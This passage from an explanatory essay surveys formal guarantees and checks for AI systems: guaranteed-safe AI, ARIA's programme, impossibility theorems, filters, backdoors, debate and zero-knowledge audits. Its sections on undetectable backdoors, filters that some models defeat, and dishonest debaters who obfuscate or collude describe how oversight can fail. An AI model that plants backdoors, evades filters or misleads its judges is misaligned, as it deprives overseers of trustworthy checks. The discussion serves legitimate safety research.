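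Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of one to start from. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

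Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need to give the temperature or specify every starting condition. Similarly, researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that would let it into a cell. The model would only have to cover a patch of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius.

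This answers the objection that a model has to simulate the whole body. But Ammann acknowledges that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current science. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA, without needing a virus to get it into the cell.

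The disagreement is largely about whether people can build models cautious enough to be true but precise enough to be useful. Engineers already use cautious models of aircraft and other machines, so it seems too strong to call the idea "risible", as one commenter on Ammann's reply did. But nobody has yet built such a model for anything as complicated as infection.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can specify some harms. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against misinformation would have to account for what viewers already believe. Ammann largely agrees. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

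Even for software, the property that matters can be hard to write down. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a programmer could prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the programmer would need a description of every system the program might affect to state formally that it must never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet.

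Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. In response, Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This could work, but the trusted base would then include that hardware. Checking that a chip is what its supplier claims was a problem even for the warhead inspection device, which has a very simple processor.

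### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, launched under Dalrymple, had three technical areas. The first was to develop tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, the second to develop the machine learning, and the third to apply the results.

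In April 2025, nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to develop safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates car batteries, heat pumps and other devices on the power grid. Another planned to analyse AI that manages business processes.

ARIA also invited bids for the main machine-learning contract, which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists at £18 million for a single team. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would win, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled this part of the programme.

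In 2026 ARIA expanded the work on tools and made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It plans to turn the tools into infrastructure that anyone can use. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser.

ARIA's reason was that AI had improved faster than expected, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the approach failed. ARIA presents the move to cybersecurity as a response to advances in AI too, but this move is more revealing because it also takes the programme to an area where the world model mostly describes computers, which people designed and documented. This is closer to what Dickson thought formal verification could achieve. Supporters can fairly reply that secure software would be valuable in itself, and Ammann had already named it one of the most promising uses.

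### Where the complexity goes

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. AI agents used a system called AlphaProof Code to write most of the proof in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million on whether the machine code implements the protocol correctly. The agents worked from the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

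The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the project took four weeks and found no new flaws. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that both versions were unsafe. This was a good test because a specification that was too weak might have let the bugs through.

A proof checker with a few thousand lines of code can confirm all 6.5 million lines of Lean, so an auditor can skip nearly all of them. The auditor must still read the definitions, which the agents also helped to write. They describe what each processor instruction does, how memory works and how Linux runs a program. If one of them is wrong, the proof describes a computer that differs from the real one. Human experts reviewed every specification, as ETV Bharat (2026) reports, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to check.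 If this means 1% of the Lean code, it comes to about 65,000 lines.

Security is easier to specify for encryption, because the processor's manual defines the instructions and cryptographers have spent decades defining what counts as secure. A model of a power grid or a city would have to include things that no manual defines. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats guaranteed safety as a research priority but notes that models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

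Suppose the checker has 500 lines and the world model has a million. At 200 lines an hour, an auditor could read the checker in a morning, but the model would take about three years of full-time work. The auditor would still have gained something:

- Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the plan or the proof.
- The same world model can serve for many AI systems, so the work of checking it doesn't start again with each new one.
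- People can test the model by comparing its predictions with measurements, and specialists can each examine the part they understand.

Much of this advantage disappears if the world model is a neural network. The proof would establish only that one opaque system is safe according to another. People could still test the world model, but ordinary tests might not reveal the errors that matter. Suppose it wrongly classes one dangerous plan in a million as safe. Someone testing plans at random would rarely find such an error, but an AI that searched a billion dangerous plans for any that passed would find about a thousand.

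The specification can also leave an untrusted AI too much freedom. Sorting a list of different numbers has only one correct result, but a power grid might have billions of acceptable schedules, and an AI could choose one that causes harm the specification doesn't mention. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only whether to give that answer or decline. Most practical problems have many good answers, so she also suggests a weaker version that limits how much choice the AI has.

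### Short specifications worth proving

A proof can be useful without a definition of "harmless". Dalrymple and colleagues list several narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make listed pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time. These are much easier to specify because they concern what a device does, not everything that might follow from it. The list of pathogens would miss a new virus, but an auditor could read it and know what it covers.

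Memory safety is one narrow property that researchers have already proved for real designs. Programs find data in memory using pointers, which are ordinarily just numbers. A faulty program can calculate a wrong number and read another program's secrets. A processor design called CHERI replaces each pointer with a longer value that also records where the permitted memory begins and ends. An extra bit marks the value as genuine, so a program can't forge a pointer.

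Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes a machine-checked proof of key security properties for Morello, Arm's version of this design. The proof covers the definition of the processor's instructions. A flaw in that definition would appear in every chip that followed it and would probably be impossible to fix afterwards.

The circuits also have to match the definition. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) announced a proof of this for a smaller processor. For instruction sequences of any length, the processor performs the same memory operations as a specification written in Sail, a human-readable formal language. The researchers used a commercial verification tool, so an outsider can audit the specification more easily than the verifier. lowRISC still recommends ordinary testing.

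lowRISC puts the share of memory vulnerabilities that this kind of protection deals with at over two thirds. Such protection could also help contain an opaque AI system, because an agent that took over one program couldn't use a memory bug to read another program's encryption keys. But if its owner had given it a key for making payments, it could still use that key to send money to the wrong person.

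## What do mathematical results rule out, and what do they allow?

Even a perfect specification is useless if no tool can check it. Theorems from computer science and cybernetics do limit what a simple tool can check, but each theorem applies only under certain conditions, and many useful checks fall outside those conditions. The theorems therefore don't prove that a simple tool can never check a powerful AI system, although people often cite them as proof.

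### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is "never prints the word *launch*". To decide this property, a checker would have to correctly answer yes or no for every possible program.

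Suppose such a checker existed. Someone who wanted to know whether a program P ever stops could write a second program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints *launch*. The second program prints the word only if P stops, so the checker's answer would also show whether P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

The theorem allows a sound checker that sometimes rejects good programs. People can also restrict what gets built, for example by using a programming language in which every program stops, or by requiring a proof with each program, as in proof-carrying code.

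The theorem does not apply to a fixed network with inputs of limited size, because someone could in principle run it on every input. If the distance network reads two 32-bit numbers, there are at most 2⁶⁴ pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The obstacle is therefore computing time, as it is for ReLU networks, whose verification is NP-complete.

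By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program a model might write whether running it would cause harm. But a guard can refuse any program that comes without a proof that it is safe, or run it where it can't reach anything important.

### Requisite variety

The law of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Many people take it to mean that a simple regulator can't govern a complex system.

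Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the entry where they meet. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes small. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for every row. With *r* rows and *c* columns, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. For example, with nine rows and three columns, the regulator can't get below three outcomes unless it is given more columns to choose from.

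Suppose an agent can propose a million actions, and a guard can allow or refuse each. If Ashby's assumption held, there would be at least 500,000 different outcomes. But every entry in the "refuse" column is the same, because nothing happens. Ashby also gives a version of the law for tables in which an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, where the minimum is *r*/(*kc*). Here *r* and *k* are both a million and *c* is two, so the minimum is one half, and the law places no restriction on the guard.

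Ashby knew of such cases and mentions the tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to the same negligible disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Its example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment even though it can only increase or decrease its random movements.

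A regulator also rarely has to force a single outcome. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests, each with different tastes. Gin and sherry are enough to satisfy whoever arrives, because two of the guests will drink sherry.

The law does apply where refusing to act isn't neutral. If an autopilot does nothing in gusty weather, each gust produces a different result, so the autopilot needs many different corrections. A guard may need only two moves, but it still needs enough information to choose between them, and Ashby notes that a regulator can't do better than the information reaching it allows. A guard that checks only the address on an email must treat every email to that address alike, whether it contains a lunch invitation or a patient's records.

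### Predicting and checking

Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* is about programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it gets every next digit right. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*, even with unlimited data and computing time.

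For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence whose every digit the predictor gets wrong. A program runs the predictor on the digits so far, outputs the opposite of the predicted digit, and repeats this forever. Since this program is only slightly longer than the predictor, every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

The theorem is about learning all sequences up to some complexity, and a particular complex sequence may be easy to learn. Legg's example is a long random string followed by 0s forever. A program that always predicts 0 will learn it, however long the random string is. So the theorem doesn't rule out using a short program to predict a particular network of trillions of weights.

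Legg also proved that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates fast enough to reach the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*. A network's output would easily meet this condition. However, after seeing *n* digits, the predictor tries every program of up to *n* bits. After 100 digits, a single prediction can take up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which makes the predictor useless despite its small size.

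Unlike a predictor, a checker can wait for the system's answer. Legg's proof relies on a system that can do the opposite of what the predictor expects, but this doesn't work against a program that multiplies 83 by 97 to check whether the result is 8,051. The one-line monitor that capped the distance network's output at 10 didn't depend on predicting that output either. The drawback is that people can't find out whether an answer is acceptable until they have it.

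Another of Legg's theorems shows that no consistent system of axioms rich enough to express the claim that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n* can prove it once *n* passes some limit, even when the claim is true. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. The theorem rules out proofs of this one very general ability, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that the same program never writes outside one folder.

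### Filters that are weaker than the model

A more recent theorem, from Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), applies directly to simple guards that read each prompt and block those that would make a model produce something harmful. The guard must run faster than the model, operate without looking at the model's weights, and let innocent prompts through.

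Time-lock puzzles are messages that are quick to write but that nobody can read without a set amount of computation. If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

A similar theorem applies to filters that check a model's answers. For every model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

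Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". That goes further than their theorems, which show only that some models defeat every such filter. They accept that the models in their main result behave in a contrived way. They also note that a filter for answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a guard that refuses to delete files outside one folder can ignore the prompt, because the deletion is forbidden whatever led to it. But the theorem is a serious warning about fast filters that try to judge what a prompt means.

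### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

An inspector who has the weights might expect to do better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, and anyone who knows its secret can get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

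Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under the following conditions, no efficient algorithm can tell a network with such a backdoor from an honest one:

| What the inspector has | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the network on chosen inputs | Those from any training procedure | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
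| All the weights and the training data | One hidden layer of cosine neurons with random, fixed incoming weights | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard in the worst case |
| All the weights and the training data | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random incoming weights | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

"Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Nobody has proved the assumptions, but much of modern cryptography depends on the first, and the lattice problems are the basis for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

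The result covers every efficient inspection, including methods nobody has invented yet, whether the inspector uses a ten-line script, a huge verifier or another neural network. Suppose such a tool certifies that small changes to an input never alter a network's answer. If the tool is sound, it must reject networks with backdoors. Since it can't distinguish them from networks without backdoors, it must also reject nearly all of those, including any that are robust.

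But the results for an inspector who has the weights cover only networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, fixed and smaller than the input, the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. Under these conditions, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell a network with the backdoor from one without it.

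Language models trained in the usual way don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier result that covers some language models, but only ones that contain deliberately scrambled circuits even without a backdoor. It is therefore an open question whether a backdoor in an ordinary language model can be undetectable in this strict sense. Even a backdoor that doesn't meet that standard could be very hard to find in practice.

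One way around the theorem is to check the training instead of the finished network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the company could prove it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The bank would also have to supply or verify the random numbers, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant a backdoor. This works if the bank can specify the training, but much less well if it hired the company because it doesn't know how to do that.

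How the attacker installs the backdoor matters too. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can only add mislabelled training examples, so the network must learn from the labels what counts as a trigger. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same source, can recover the rule for triggers by repeating the attacker's training. The defender's network will learn the rule if the attacker's did, and an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

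The defender needs examples of triggers to start with, and often won't have any. And the recovered rule is another trained network, so an auditor could use it to flag triggers but couldn't read it.

### Removing what nobody can detect

Researcher Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorems, compared removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands without first checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into proofs.

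They illustrate it with a program that does arithmetic modulo *n*, so that for *n* = 100 it keeps only the last two digits. The program gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 37 and 45 safely, a user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program three other questions:

1. 37 + 80, which gives 17
2. 45 − 80, which gives 65
3. 17 + 65, which gives 82

The added 80 cancels out, so 82 is the answer to the original question, which the program never received. All three answers will be right in at least 55% of such runs. If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error soon becomes tiny. The wrapper is a few lines long, and whoever writes it doesn't need to know which questions the program gets wrong.

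An attacker could defeat this simple version by corrupting every pair of numbers that adds up to 82, which is only 1% of all pairs. The methods that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose for networks guard against this by making each query look like an ordinary random input. An attacker therefore can't corrupt many of the answers without making the network visibly inaccurate.

These methods require no trust in the network and no access to its weights, but their guarantee holds only if the true answers have a simple structure. The answers must be close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Predicting a price might meet this condition, but recognising a pedestrian almost certainly doesn't, and tasks like that are the main reason people use large networks.

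The 2022 paper describes a method that averages the network's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This method depends on a different condition, that the true answer varies smoothly with the input. If it does, averaging removes any backdoor that works through changes much smaller than the alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can get around this by using a larger change.

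### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Randomness can also help a weak machine check a strong one. Most of the work in running a large network is matrix multiplication. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication.

Suppose someone claims that *A* times *B* is *C*. The checker makes a random list *r* of 0s and 1s, one for each column of *C*. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If the claim is true, the two always match.

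In one example, *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product has 51 in place of 50.

- If *r* is (1, 1), *B* times *r* is (11, 15), and *A* times that is (41, 93). But *C* times *r* is (41, 94), so the checker rejects the claim.
- If *r* is (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43), and the checker misses the error.

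The error is in the second column, so the checker catches it whenever the second number in *r* is 1, which is half the time. For matrices of any size, with errors anywhere, the checker succeeds at least half the time. If we keep every number in *r* fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row, so the mismatch can't be zero for both values.

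Each trial therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time. The chance that 20 independent trials all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while checking the result with twenty trials takes about 1 billion. This reduction in work depends on the network handling many inputs together. For a single input, each layer only multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, and checking that takes as much work as doing it.

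The check certifies that the product is right, except for that small chance of error. It works only if whoever produced *C* couldn't predict *r*. If the checker always used (1, 0), a cheat could put anything in the second column of *C*. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make even a correctly computed product fail to match. A correct product shows only that the machine ran the network properly, and the network could still have a backdoor.

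### Questioning a stronger machine

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks a claim by asking a series of random questions of a prover that may be far more powerful. An honest prover can convince the verifier if the claim is true, but no prover, however much computing power it has, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability.

For example, let *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, and suppose the prover claims that *f* adds up to 10 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9.

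1. The verifier asks for the total over *y* as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 5*x* + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie. The prover has to send something else, such as 6*x* + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4. The prover's formula gives 26, so the prover must now defend the claim that *f*(4, 0) + *f*(4, 1) = 26. The true total is 22.
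3. The verifier asks for *f*(4, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The prover needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 26, and sends 18*y* + 4.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 130. The verifier works out *f*(4, 7) directly, gets 102, and rejects the claim.

A cheating prover can escape detection only if the verifier happens to pick a number where a false formula and the true one agree. Both formulas describe straight lines, so they agree at one number at most. If the verifier picks at random from 1,000 numbers in each of the two rounds, the prover's chance of escaping is at most 1 in 500.

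With two variables, it would be easier to add up the four cases. But with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ cases, and the same method takes only 100 rounds. Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited time can use this method to check any claim that a program could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the program would need longer than the age of the universe to run (a theorem known as IP = PSPACE).

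Interactive proofs certify a precisely stated claim, and they depend on the prover being unable to predict the verifier's random choices. An honest prover may need more computation than is feasible, so researchers have developed doubly-efficient proofs, in which the prover does a manageable amount of work and the verifier does much less.

### Two debaters and a judge

Many questions about AI involve human judgement that no formula can replace. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one won. Their theory allowed both debaters unlimited computing power.

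In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In a simple example, one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps. The other disputes it and asks for the intermediate result after step 500,000. If the final result is wrong, one of the two halves must contain an error, and the second debater says which. After 20 rounds of halving, a single step remains, and the judge checks only that step. The step could also be a question for a person, such as whether a sentence is misleading.

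The debate certifies the answer if the honest debater can redo the calculation and the judge is right about the last step. The debaters must also be real opponents, because if they work together to mislead the judge, nobody points out the error.

A debater may also be unable to find an error that certainly exists. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into thousands of smaller ones that all seem equally plausible, so that no one can tell which one is false. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it has been a focus of recent research.

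In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate a flaw. The method's guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion. Some true claims may have no stable argument.

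Also in 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving set out four further conditions for relying on a model trained through debate. The model must have become good at debating, success at debating must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and its work must tolerate some mistakes. These are claims about training, so a proof about the rules of debate cannot establish them.

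*How to Avoid Debate* returns to a single prover, which removes the need to assume that one of two debaters is honest. It extends doubly-efficient proofs to calculations that consult an outside source of answers, which could be a person.

### Auditing a hidden model

Companies often refuse to publish their weights. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company convince an auditor that its weights have some property without revealing anything else about them.

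Suppose a school has divided a class into three teams so that no two pupils who refuse to work together are on the same team. It wants to prove this without revealing the teams. In each round, the school assigns the colours red, blue and green to the teams at random and seals each pupil's colour in an envelope. An inspector picks one pair of pupils who refuse to work together and opens their envelopes, which must contain different colours. Because the school reassigns the colours every round, the inspector learns nothing else.

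If there are 100 such pairs and the division breaks the rule for even one, each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the violation. The chance that a false claim goes undetected through 2,000 rounds is less than one in 500 million.

For a model, the company replaces the envelopes with a cryptographic commitment, a short published number that fixes the weights without revealing them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system built on this principle. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Outsiders can then ask further questions, such as whether the data included a particular copyrighted work, and the company can prove its answers. The network's design remains public. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers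 and simple recommender systems, with little or no loss of accuracy.

An auditor who accepts such a proof can be confident that the company has weights and data that fit the claim, a property that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls knowledge soundness. This property depends on the cryptography and on the program that checks the proof. The auditor also needs evidence that the company serves customers with the committed model and that the committed data is what it appears to be.

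Producing these proofs takes far more computation than the training or the audit itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes attempts to combine the proofs for many training steps efficiently, which is needed for anything larger than toy examples. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where the auditor wants to rely on cryptography alone. It recommends checking a sample when there is a constant stream of requests, and using secure hardware when the auditor is willing to trust it.

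Even if zero-knowledge proofs took little compute, an audit of hidden weights could establish only what someone could check with full access to them. If no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal a backdoor, a zero-knowledge version of that inspection can't either. A proof that covers training would establish more, provided it also covers the source of the random numbers used.
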